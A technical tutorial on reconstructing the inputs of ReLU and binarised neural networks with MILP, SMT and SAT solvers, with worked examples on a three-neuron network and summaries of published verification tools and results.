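# Reconstructing the inputs of ReLU networks with constraint solvers, and whether hidden states can be reached

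## Running a ReLU network backwards: the problem and its terms

A neural network computes an output, such as a label, from an input, such as an image. Running it backwards means starting from an output, or from the values at some layer inside the network, and working out which inputs lead there. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes a continuous function made of pieces, and within each piece the output is a linear formula in the input plus a constant. Constraint solvers, which are general-purpose programs for solving systems of constraints, can therefore search the pieces exactly. However, a network of ordinary size can have far too many pieces to search, and a set of internal values can satisfy some of the network's equations even though no input produces it.

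### A network small enough to solve by hand

A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons, or units. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total is its pre-activation, *a*. The ReLU then replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(*a*) = max(0, *a*). A whole layer computes h = ReLU(Wv + b), where v is the vector of the previous layer's outputs, W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. The layers before the output are the hidden layers, and a hidden state is the vector of values at one of them.

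Take a network with one input x between −3 and 3, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

For x = 2.5, the hidden pre-activations are 2.5 and −2.5, the hidden state is (2.5, 0), and the output is 1.5. The hidden layer splits x into its positive and negative parts, which sum to the absolute value of x, and the output is whatever remains after subtracting 1 from that sum.

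A ReLU is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. The list of which ReLUs are on for a given input is the activation pattern. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, define a linear region as the set of inputs that share such a pattern. On each region the network is an affine function, meaning a linear formula plus a constant. The example network has four:

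| Inputs | h1 | h2 | y | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 ≤ x < −1 | off | on | on | y = −x − 1 |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | off | on | off | y = 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | on | off | off | y = 0 |
| 1 < x ≤ 3 | on | off | on | y = x − 1 |

Three ReLUs have eight combinations of on and off. Four are in the table. A fifth, "all off", occurs only at x = 0, which Huchette and colleagues would not count as a proper region because a single point has no interior. The other three never occur. Two would require x to be both positive and negative, and the third would require y to be on when h1 and h2 are both zero, but y's pre-activation is then −1.

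The definition of a region varies a little. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) define it as a maximal connected set of inputs that share one formula, and note that the two definitions give different regions when a whole layer outputs zero. That happens in this example, where everything from −1 to 1 is a single region under their definition because y = 0 throughout.

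Suppose the target output is y = 1. In the leftmost region, −x − 1 = 1 gives x = −2, and in the rightmost, x − 1 = 1 gives x = 2. Between −1 and 1 the output is always 0, so no input there reaches the target. The only solutions are x = 2, with hidden state (2, 0), and x = −2, with hidden state (0, 2).

The preimage of an output or hidden state is the set of all inputs that produce it. The preimage of a set of outputs or hidden states is the set of all inputs that produce any member of that set. The preimage of y = 1 is {−2, 2}, which is not convex. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, and the midpoint here, x = 0, gives y = 0. Preimages in larger networks can also be non-convex. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) recall an old result for such networks. If linear inequalities describe the target set, its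 preimage is a union of polyhedra, each of which is also the solution set of some linear inequalities. There may be exponentially many of these polyhedra.

### The solvers

Four kinds of problem recur in this work, and mature software exists for solving each. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) reviews three of them (SAT, SMT and mixed-integer programming) as the procedures that researchers had most often applied to constraints encoding networks.

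SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of finding true/false values that make a Boolean formula true. The formula "(p or q) and not p" has one solution, p false and q true. A SAT solver returns such values or reports that none exist.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with background theories such as arithmetic over the real numbers, so a formula can contain statements like "x + y ≤ 3" alongside Boolean ones. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with specialised procedures for those theories. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver whose theory includes the ReLU as a constraint.

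A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear objective over real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, and in practice they routinely solve very large instances. The solution set of an LP is always convex, so a single LP in x alone cannot have exactly −2 and 2 as its solutions, but solving one LP per linear region can find both.

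A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. The big-M encoding expresses a ReLU network in linear inequalities by giving each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. The solver must choose these 0/1 values as well as the real-valued variables, and choosing the 0/1 values is what makes the problem hard.

### One input, all inputs, or none

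People use "inverting a network" for at least three different jobs.

The most modest task is to find one input that produces a target output. *Mixed Integer Neural Inverse Design* (2021) does this for design problems, where the network predicts how a design will perform and the user wants a design with a given performance. The solver minimises the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between prediction and target, and the user can require some inputs to be whole numbers. Finding such an input is NP-hard in general, and *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) gives a proof for two-layer networks with binary inputs. Checking an answer only requires running the network forward once and comparing its output with the target.

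Finding all inputs that give a specified output, or range of outputs, means computing the preimage. For the example network, x = 2 is a correct answer, but finding it doesn't reveal that x = −2 is another. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on 100 samples of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. They found two intervals, roughly −80.9 to −77.4 and 68.5 to 71.5. The true parabola reaches those values between 44.7 and 45.8 on either side of zero, so the network kept the parabola's two-sided shape but not its symmetry or scale. Sampling inputs could have shown the same thing, but only if someone already knew which inputs to sample.

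Computing the exact preimage of a large network is usually infeasible. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, say provable methods are limited because the problem is #P-hard (#P is the class of counting problems). Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, approximate the preimage with either a set containing only inputs that reach the target or a set containing every such input.

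The remaining task is to prove that no input reaches the target. For the same parabola network, Forets and Schilling computed the preimage of all outputs at or below zero and found it empty, which proves that the network never outputs a negative number. Such a proof holds only for the inputs in its domain. In the example network, no x between −3 and 3 gives y = 2.5, because the largest output there is 2, but if the domain extends to 4, x = 3.5 gives that output.

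A single query can either find an input or prove that none exists. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) defines its problem as finding values that agree with the network and satisfy the stated constraints, or concluding that no such values exist. The optimisation version can also show that a target is unreachable, if the solver proves that the smallest possible distance to it is above zero.

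### Why interpretability needs more than a search

Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a network do, and much of it concerns single units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to unit activation, and holds that a good one describes which inputs cause a high activation and which do not. The second part is harder to establish, because even after a few examples show that a unit fires on feathers, no number of examples can show that it fires on nothing else.

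Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used a MILP solver on this problem. Their network, very small even for 2017, classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels and had three hidden layers of eight ReLUs. For each hidden unit, they computed the input that activates it most and proved that no input does better. Each run took at most a second. A maximum of zero would have proved that no input in the domain activates the unit. A preliminary gradient-based search they also tried often failed to find any input with an activation above zero. However, Fischetti and Jo could make out no visual pattern in the solver's provably best inputs.

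The gradient-based alternative has a longer record on images, and on far larger networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, take the vector Φ₀ that a network's layer computes for some image and look for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the layer's vector for x, R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They start from random noise and improve x by gradient descent. From one vector of 1,000 numbers, taken near the output of a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, they obtained five different reconstructions of the same picture, which is good evidence that the layer discards detail.

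But the objective is not convex, so a failed search does not prove that no solution exists. In the example network, plain gradient descent on (y − 1)² reaches x = 2 from x = 1.5 and x = −2 from x = −1.5. If it starts strictly between −1 and 1, it never moves, because the output is flat there and the gradient is zero. For the impossible target y = 2.5, it also stops with some error remaining, at best at the edge of the domain, where y = 2. The remaining error alone does not show whether a solution exists.

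Recovering a network's weights is a separate problem from the one treated here, in which the weights are known and the input is unknown, but it goes by similar names. Rolnick and Körding assume that the weights are secret and that an outsider can choose inputs and observe outputs. Their algorithm looks for the points where the slope of the output changes because a ReLU switches on or off. It then deduces the weights from the arrangement of those points, up to the order and scale of the neurons.

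### What a proposed solution may satisfy

Suppose a solver returns a hidden state and claims that it leads to the target. The claim can mean four things, from weakest to strongest:

1. The state satisfies a relaxation: the values meet a loosened version of the network's equations.
2. The state satisfies the constraints of the later layers only: computing forward from it gives the target, whatever came before.
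3. A real-valued input produces the state: some input in the stated domain leads to it through the ordinary forward pass, which makes it a realisable state.
4. An admissible input produces the state: the input is one that the deployed network can receive, such as a string of bytes, an 8-bit image or a sequence of tokens.

Each condition implies those above it, as long as the relaxation loosens the same later-layer equations. (A relaxation of the whole network can rule out states that the last layer alone would accept.)

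The example network distinguishes all four. If we relax its last equation to the two inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ h1 + h2 − 1, the state (0.5, 0.5) with y = 1 satisfies both, even though the real last layer maps (0.5, 0.5) to 0. Relaxations are useful for ruling out solutions, because if the relaxed constraints have no solution, the original ones have none either.

With the exact last equation restored, the target y = 1 requires h1 + h2 = 2. Infinitely many states satisfy this, including (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), but only (2, 0) and (0, 2) are realisable, meaning that some input produces them, because every input makes h1 or h2 zero. Fischetti and Jo describe the same asymmetry in their MILP model. Fixing the input determines every other value, so a consistent solution always exists, but there may be none if the on/off variables are fixed at random. This problem also arises when researchers steer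 a language model by altering its hidden state directly, without knowing whether any prompt would produce the altered state.

If the device feeding the network reports only whole numbers, both answers to y = 1 are admissible. For y = 1.5, the answers are 2.5 and −2.5, which solve every equation but are inadmissible because the network will never receive them.

An admissible input can still be one that would never occur in practice. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) deliberately constructed such a case by inserting "silent units" into a standard image classifier. Their biases were so negative that the units stayed at zero on every training image, but synthetic images optimised to maximise their activation did switch them on. These synthetic images were nearly the same for all 512 units of the layer, and the classifier's validation accuracy did not change. A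 solver searching for any image that activates a silent unit would correctly report that one exists, though an auditor who knew only the training images would have no reason to expect it.

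## Writing a network as constraints a solver can read

A linear program cannot contain the equation h = max(0, a) directly, because the solution set of a linear program must be convex and the bent graph of a ReLU is not. A MILP solver uses a 0/1 variable to choose a side of the bend. An SMT solver can keep the ReLU as a separate rule and choose a side only when necessary. A SAT solver does not use real numbers, so it can only handle networks whose values are whole numbers or single bits.

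### One ReLU as four inequalities

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation a always lies between a lower bound l, which is negative, and an upper bound u, which is positive. (If both had the same sign, the neuron would be stable, and either h = a or h = 0 would describe it completely.) The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a stop the output h from falling below max(0, a). To stop it from rising above, we need h ≤ a when the ReLU is on and h ≤ 0 when it is off. Imposing both at once would leave no solution except at a = 0, so the big-M encoding adds a variable z that disables whichever one does not apply:

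- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u·z
- h ≤ a − l(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

When z = 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a, this gives h = a, and h ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. The third line becomes h ≤ u, which excludes nothing. When z = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ a requires a ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes 0 ≤ a − l, which always holds because a is never below l. When a = 0, both values of z are allowed and give h = 0. The "M" in the name is the usual letter for a constant large enough that an inequality excludes nothing, and here −l and u are those constants.

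Fischetti and Jo reach the same encoding by writing the pre-activation a as h − s, where h and s are at least zero and are meant to be the positive and negative parts of a. For a = 2 the intended answer is h = 2 and s = 0, but h = 5 and s = 3 also fits. Minimising h + s would remove the surplus, but it would also wrongly favour inputs with small pre-activations. A 0/1 variable that forces either h or s to zero removes the surplus without this bias. Max pooling, an operation in image networks that outputs the largest of several values, can be encoded similarly. Each value gets a 0/1 variable, exactly one of these variables is 1, and the output must be at least as large as every value and no larger than the one whose variable is 1.

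### The example network as one program

In the example network x lies between −3 and 3, so both hidden pre-activations do too. Each of h1 and h2 then lies between 0 and 3, and h1 + h2 − 1 lies between −1 and 5. With these bounds, the question "which x gives y = 1?" becomes:

- −3 ≤ x ≤ 3
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ 3·z1, h1 ≤ x + 3(1 − z1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ −x, h2 ≤ 3·z2, h2 ≤ −x + 3(1 − z2)
- y ≥ 0, y ≥ h1 + h2 − 1, y ≤ 5·z3, y ≤ h1 + h2 − 1 + (1 − z3)
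- z1, z2 and z3 are each 0 or 1
- y = 1

Since y = 1, the inequality y ≤ 5·z3 forces z3 = 1, so h1 + h2 = 2. Four combinations of z1 and z2 remain. If both are 0, then h1 = h2 = 0, and if both are 1, then h1 = x and h2 = −x. Both cases fail because h1 + h2 is 0 instead of 2. If z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, then x = 2, and if z1 = 0 and z2 = 1, then x = −2.

To test whether any input can produce a given hidden state, we replace the last line of the program with constraints that set h1 and h2 to that state's values. For the unrealisable state (1, 1), setting h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 forces z1 = z2 = 1. This requires both x = 1 and x = −1, so the program has no solution.

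We can also minimise the distance between the output and the target instead of requiring them to be equal. For the target 1, we replace y = 1 with the constraints d ≥ y − 1 and d ≥ 1 − y, where d is a new variable, and minimise d. For any given y, the smallest possible d is |y − 1|, and every constraint is linear. With several outputs, each gets its own d, and the solver minimises their sum, which is the L1 distance. For the target 1, the minimum is 0. For the target 2.5, which the network cannot reach, the minimum is 0.5, at x = 3 and x = −3. With the constraint y = 2.5, the solver would report only that no solution exists.

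Fischetti and Jo used this construction to solve for an altered input image. They required a digit classifier to score a chosen wrong digit at least 20% above every other digit, and minimised the L1 distance from the original image. Changing two or three pixels was sometimes enough.

### Why loose bounds weaken the encoding

A MILP solver starts by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into an LP. If this relaxation has no solution, the search ends. If its solution contains a fractional z, the solver examines z = 0 and z = 1 separately. The closer the relaxation is to the true ReLU, the fewer splits the solver needs.

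How much it adds depends on l and u. For a given a, the inequalities h ≤ u·z and h ≤ a − l(1 − z) allow the largest h when z = (a − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, this describes a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower sides. At a = 0, where the correct output is 0, the relaxation allows any h from 0 to −lu/(u − l). This upper limit is 1.5 for bounds of −3 and 3, and 50 for bounds of −100 and 100.

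The bound of 5 in the example program is loose, because h1 and h2 can never both be 3. The target y = 2.5 is unreachable, but setting x = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5 and all three z variables to 0.5 satisfies every inequality, so the LP cannot rule it out and the solver has to split. The true maximum of h1 + h2 − 1 is 2. With that bound, the last ReLU's third inequality becomes y ≤ 2·z3. Since z3 is at most 1, this excludes y = 2.5, and the LP alone proves that no input reaches the target.

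A bound can also be too tight. If the first hidden neuron had an upper bound of 1, the program would exclude x = 2 and return only x = −2. Solvers therefore need bounds that are valid and tight, and tightening them before the search is standard.

Even with perfect bounds, the relaxation allows hidden states that no input produces. For example, x = 0, h1 = h2 = 1 and y = 1 satisfy the LP with z1 = z2 = 0.5 and z3 = 1. An LP solution is a reconstruction only when every z is a whole number.

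### The tightest formulation of a single neuron

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call a formulation ideal if the 0/1 variables have whole-number values at every corner of its LP relaxation. An LP with a bounded feasible set always has an optimal solution at a corner, so with an ideal formulation of a single neuron, an LP solver can correctly optimise any linear objective over that neuron without splitting on the 0/1 variables.

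Big-M is already ideal for a neuron with one input and tight bounds, but usually not for a neuron with several inputs, because its upper inequalities depend only on the weighted sum a, not on the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a neuron with pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output is 0, but the big-M relaxation also allows an output of 0.25, with z = 0.5. The tightest convex relaxation allows only 0 there, because the input (1, 0) is a corner of the square of possible inputs and so is not an average of other inputs.

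The big-M relaxation's error can grow with the number of inputs. For example, a neuron might add 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, their sum and the neuron's output are both 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 50.

The tighter inequalities come from treating a fractional z as a mixture. Imagine that the input x is the sum of an "off" part, with weight 1 − z, and an "on" part, with weight z. Only the "on" part contributes to the output. For input i with weight wᵢ, let Lᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and Uᵢ the end that makes it largest. Two limits then apply to the contribution of input i:

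- It is at most wᵢUᵢz, because the "on" part cannot exceed its share of the range.
- It is at most wᵢxᵢ − wᵢLᵢ(1 − z), because the "off" part must account for at least its own share.

The output h is at most the sum of these contributions plus bz, where b is the bias. Choosing one of the two limits for each input gives a valid inequality, and a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such choices. Using the limit with Uᵢ for every input gives h ≤ u·z, and using the one with Lᵢ for every input gives h ≤ a − l(1 − z). Big-M includes these two inequalities but omits all those that mix the two kinds of limit.

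Anderson and colleagues prove that the whole family, together with the two lower inequalities, is ideal, and that no inequality in the family is redundant when the neuron is not stable. A neuron connected to 784 pixels would need about 10²³⁶ inequalities, far too many to write down.

A solver needs only the inequalities that its current LP solution violates, and it can find the worst violation in time proportional to the number of inputs. This step is called separation. The solver computes the two limits for each input, sums the smaller ones, and adds bz. If h is larger than this total, the solver adds the corresponding inequality to the program and solves again. Otherwise, h satisfies the whole family. In the two-input example, the limits at z = 0.5 are 0.5 and 1 for the first input, and 0.5 and 0 for the second. The smaller ones sum to 0.5, and adding bz = −0.75 gives −0.25. The proposed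 output of 0.25 exceeds that, so one new inequality removes the false solution.

Anderson and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, measuring how far a small change to an image could raise the score of a wrong digit above that of the right one. On a network with two small convolutional layers and a layer of 16 ReLUs, their method took 174 seconds on average, compared with 1,233 seconds for big-M with the standard settings of Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Big-M failed to finish within 30 minutes on 79 of the 100 problems. On a larger network, they compared only the bounds available before any splitting. Their method took 8 seconds to reach a bound about 3% worse than the one Gurobi took 613 seconds to find.

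Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) offer intermediate options in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They divide a neuron's inputs into groups and apply the mixture idea to each group's sum instead of to each input. One group per input gives the tightest relaxation, and using fewer groups makes the program smaller but the relaxation looser.

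A network's formulation may not be ideal even if the formulation of each neuron is. In the example, both hidden neurons have one input and tight bounds, so each neuron's formulation is as tight as it can be. The linear relaxation still allows the false state (1.5, 1.5) at x = 0, because no constraint on a single neuron enforces that h1 and h2 cannot both be positive.

### SMT: keeping the ReLU as a rule

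An SMT solver for ordinary linear arithmetic can express a ReLU with pre-activation a and output h as a choice: either a ≥ 0 and h = a, or a ≤ 0 and h = 0. The solver may have to try up to 2ⁿ combinations of these choices for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* instead gives each neuron two real variables, a and h, and adds the rule h = ReLU(a). The weights and biases become linear equations.

The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for LPs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations, though some may temporarily be out of bounds. It repairs the out-of-bounds values one at a time. Reluplex also lets a neuron's two variables temporarily disagree, and repairs that as well. On the example network with target y = 1, a run could go as follows:

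1. Start with x = 0. Both hidden neurons output 0, the last pre-activation is −1, and y = 0. Every rule holds, but y should be 1.
2. Set y to 1. The last ReLU is now broken, because ReLU(−1) is 0.
3. Raise the last pre-activation to 1. This requires h1 + h2 = 2, so the solver raises h1 to 2. The first hidden ReLU is now broken, because its pre-activation is still 0.
4. Raise that pre-activation to 2, which sets x = 2. The other hidden pre-activation becomes −2 and its output is already 0, so every rule holds.

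The solver found x = 2 without deciding in advance which ReLUs are on. If it had raised h2 at step 3, it would have found x = −2. *Reluplex* works through a similar example with the same two hidden neurons, also without a split.

Repairs alone can go on forever, because fixing one ReLU can break another. In the implementation, once the solver had repaired the same ReLU five times, it split the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. Proving that y = 2.5 is unreachable needs such a split. A positive y means that the last ReLU is on, so h1 + h2 = 3.5. If the first hidden ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so h2 = 0 and h1 would have to be 3.5, but h1 = x, which is at most 3. If it is off, h1 = 0 and h2 would have to be 3.5, which is also too large. Checking these two cases is enough to prove that no input exists, although three ReLUs have eight on/off combinations. On larger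 networks, the bounds derived after a split also often determined whether other ReLUs were on or off, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

The first test in *Reluplex* was close to an inversion task. It used two networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and eight queries, each for an input that raises a given output to at least a given value. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three, each in about a second, and reached the four-hour limit on the others. Among general-purpose SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT answered two each, and Z3 and CVC4 answered none. All eight queries had solutions. Proving that a query has no solution took much longer: for one safety property, the proofs for 41 networks took 394,517 seconds in total (about 2.7 hours per network)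 and more than 1.5 million splits.

The comparison is also old, and its low score for MILP doesn't settle how good the method is. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, can now pass a whole problem to Gurobi. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0* that they added this mode because Gurobi and their own solver tend to do well on different problems.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but by version 2.0 DeepSoI had replaced the original repair method as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU's output is from the correct value for its input, and tries to reduce the total to zero while considering only points that satisfy the convex relaxation. If it stops making progress, the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest effect on the total.

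Marabou also makes each split take less computation. It introduces an extra variable equal to h − a, which for a ReLU is the same as Fischetti and Jo's s. It can then turn a ReLU on by setting the upper bound of s to zero, or off by setting the upper bound of h to zero. Neither change adds an equation, so the solver doesn't have to rebuild its table of equations. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

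When Marabou finds no solution, it can produce a proof that a separate program can check. The proof is a tree of the cases examined, with a short calculation at the end of each branch showing that the branch's linear constraints contradict one another. This is useful for a claim that no input produces a certain hidden state, because running the network forward can check a proposed input but can't establish that none exists.

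### SAT for whole-number networks

If a neuron can take only finitely many whole-number values, the simplest SAT encoding gives it one Boolean variable per value and requires exactly one of them to be true. If the example network accepts only whole numbers, x needs seven variables, for −3 to 3, and h1 and h2 need four each, for 0 to 3. Combining the two hidden ranges gives six possible values for y, from 0 to 5, so the network needs 21 variables in total.

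Clauses then encode how the input determines the hidden values, and how those determine the output. A clause is a set of conditions of which at least one must hold. For example, "if x = 2 then h1 = 2" becomes "x is not 2, or h1 is 2". The last neuron needs a clause for every pair of hidden values, such as "h1 is not 2, or h2 is not 0, or y is 1". Requiring y = 1 eliminates every pair except (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The clauses for x eliminate (1, 1), because h1 = 1 only when x = 1, which makes h2 = 0. This leaves x = 2 or x = −2.

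In this encoding, the ReLU takes no extra work because it is only an entry in a lookup table, but addition, which is easy for an LP, becomes difficult. A neuron with ten inputs that each take four values has 4¹⁰, or about a million, input combinations. The usual fix is to add one input at a time and give each running total its own set of variables. With weights of 1, the final total in this example needs only 31 variables. Larger weights widen the range of totals, and fractional weights must first be scaled up to whole numbers, so the method suits networks with small whole-number weights and inputs, such as a network built to compute the MD5 hash function.

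### SAT for binarised networks

Binarised networks suit constraint solvers better than ReLU networks do. Their weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so a hidden state is a string of bits. Each neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU, but the same inversion questions apply.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translate such a network into clauses without approximation. The key step turns each neuron into a counting constraint. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. An input that has the same sign as its weight adds 1 to the sum, and any other input subtracts 1. If k of the three inputs match, the sum is k − (3 − k) − 0.5 = 2k − 3.5, which is positive when k is at least 1.75. Since k is a whole number, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two inputs match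 their weights. Rounding the threshold to a whole number removes the fractional bias from the constraint, along with the scaling constants that a trained network applies before taking the sign, without changing the neuron's output.

A sequential counter then expresses "at least D of these n conditions hold" in clauses. It introduces a variable r(i, j), which is true when at least j of the first i conditions hold. This is the case if at least j of the first i − 1 conditions hold, or if at least j − 1 of them hold and condition i does too. Each case translates into a few short clauses, and the neuron's output equals r(n, D). The counter needs up to n × D extra variables per neuron.

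For 180 of 200 handwritten digits, the SAT version determined whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level could alter the label. An integer-programming version of the same constraints did so for 130.

Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the network at a hidden layer. One formula covers the permitted inputs and the first block of layers, and a second covers the rest. The solver uses the first formula to find an input and its hidden state, then uses the second to check whether that state leads to the wanted output. If it doesn't, the solver derives a condition from the failure that excludes a whole group of hidden states, and tries again. Every state it tests is realisable because it came from an input. The split method settled 197 of 200 cases on rotated digits, compared with 179 for the single formula, but did slightly worse on ordinary digits.

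### Recovering images from a label

Suhail, Chakraborty and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets*, used the encoding to find inputs that produce a chosen output. They shrank handwritten digits to 10 by 10 binary pixels and trained a network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which was about 75% accurate. They used NPAQ, a public tool, to convert the network into a formula with more than 60,000 variables and 100,000 clauses. They then fixed the output to the label "2" and drew 100 solutions with CMSGen, a program that samples solutions roughly uniformly instead of returning the first one it finds.

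Suhail and colleagues fed the recovered images back into the network, which gave every image the intended label. Several looked nothing like a 2, or like anything in the training data. The researchers treat these as classification errors that could be dangerous in safety-critical uses, and they suggest retraining the network with an extra "garbage" label for them.

The odd images are less surprising than they may seem. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images of this size, about 10³⁰, and the network assigns each one of ten labels. Almost all of them look like noise, so a roughly uniform sample from any label with a sizeable share of the images will be mostly noise too. The experiment shows that an exact solver can find correct preimages of a label, but a label contains far too little information for the solver to recover the image someone actually supplied.

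A second experiment used a poorly trained network with 25 inputs that never seemed to output the label "8". The solver proved that no input produces that label. However, 25 binary pixels allow only about 34 million images, so a computer could have tried them all. The solver has an advantage at sizes like 100 pixels, where trying every image is impossible.

Both networks are tiny, and the target in each case was a label rather than a hidden state. But the formula also has variables for the hidden neurons, so fixing those 20 variables would change the problem to finding which images, if any, produce a given hidden state.

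### A solver that reads neurons directly

According to Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), translating every neuron into clauses can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses for a network of only a few hundred neurons. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, avoids this translation by directly accepting constraints of the form "this output is true exactly when at least k of these inputs are true".

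For each neuron, it keeps count of the true inputs and the undecided ones, and uses these counts to draw conclusions in both directions. If k inputs are true, the output must be true. If the output is true and the true and undecided inputs together number exactly k, every undecided input must be true. The second rule passes information from outputs back to inputs, which inversion requires.

Yang and colleagues tested CryptoMiniSat-BNN on 125 problems with no solution, taken from a benchmark about the robustness of binarised networks. With a limit of 500 seconds per problem, it solved all 125, while CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver given the translated clauses, solved 77. On the problems both could solve, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was 26 times faster on average. It was also 3 times faster than RoundingSat, which works with linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. It was only twice as fast as MiniSatCS,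 an earlier solver that also reads neurons directly, and both solved all 960 problems in the benchmark. Most of the gain over ordinary SAT solving thus comes from reading neurons directly, which MiniSatCS already did.

MiniSatCS does not produce proofs. CryptoMiniSat-BNN writes a proof whenever it finds that no solution exists, and a formally verified program checked 124 of the 125 proofs within the time limit. Including checking time, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL with its own checker. During development, the proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver that ordinary testing had difficulty finding.

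The same constraints also speed up approximate counting of solutions. Yang and colleagues obtained fully checked counts for 827 of the 960 problems, compared with 41 using translated clauses, and their method was 218 times faster on the problems both methods finished. With their settings, an estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with probability at least 80%. For an inversion query, such a count would estimate how many inputs share a given output or hidden state. The benchmark did not include such queries, so the speed-ups may not carry over to them.

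The choice between MILP, SMT and SAT depends mainly on the kind of numbers a network uses. In the table, n is the number of inputs to a neuron and D is how many of those inputs must match their weights.

| Route | Kind of network | Variables per neuron | Exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP with big-M | ReLU networks with real-valued weights | One real and one 0/1; no 0/1 variable if the neuron is stable | Usually not: floating point, with small tolerances |
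| SMT with a ReLU rule | ReLU networks with real-valued weights | Two real, linked by the rule | Not in Reluplex, which uses floating point; general-purpose SMT solvers usually are exact |
| SAT, whole numbers | Networks whose neurons take a limited set of whole-number values | One Boolean per possible value, plus those for running totals | Yes |
| SAT, binarised | Networks with weights and activations of 1 or −1 | One Boolean, plus up to n × D for the counter; no counter if the solver reads neurons directly | Yes |

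## How solvers search, and how the problem is made smaller first

Whichever encoding a solver uses, it has to decide which ReLUs are on and which are off. It could try all eight combinations for the example network, but not all 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. Solvers therefore rule out large groups of combinations at once, and prove before the search starts that some ReLUs have only one possible setting.

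### Branch and bound

Take the big-M program for the target y = 1, which requires z3 = 1 and h1 + h2 = 2. Its LP relaxation allows the false solution x = 0 with hidden state (1, 1) and z1 = z2 = 0.5, although the true hidden state at x = 0 is (0, 0). Because z1 and z2 are fractional, the solver picks one of them, say z1, and branches:

1. With z1 = 1, the constraints force h1 = x and x ≥ 0. The second neuron's pre-activation, −x, can no longer be positive, so that neuron is now stable and h2 = 0. This leaves h1 = 2, so x = 2.
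2. With z1 = 0, the constraints force h1 = 0 and x ≤ 0. The second neuron now has h2 = −x, so x = −2.

A solver can stop after the first branch if it needs only one input, but it has to deal with both branches to find every input or to prove that there are none.

In the first branch, the second neuron also becomes stable. If the solver keeps the old bounds of −3 and 3 for −x, the LP still allows a false solution, x = 1 with hidden state (1, 1) and z2 = 1/3, and another split may be necessary. Recomputing the bounds after each split avoids this.

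The "bound" in the name refers to a bound on the objective. Suppose the goal is to maximize y, starting with the loose upper bound of 5 on the last pre-activation. The first LP gives a maximum of 2.5. The true maximum can't be higher, because a relaxation only adds possibilities. With z1 = 1 and updated bounds, the LP maximum drops to 2, at x = 3, and every z is a whole number, so the network does output y = 2 at x = 3. The LP maximum for the other branch is also 2, so no input there can give a larger y than the one already found, and the solver discards that branch without splitting it further. In a large network, one discarded branch can contain an enormous number of on/off combinations.

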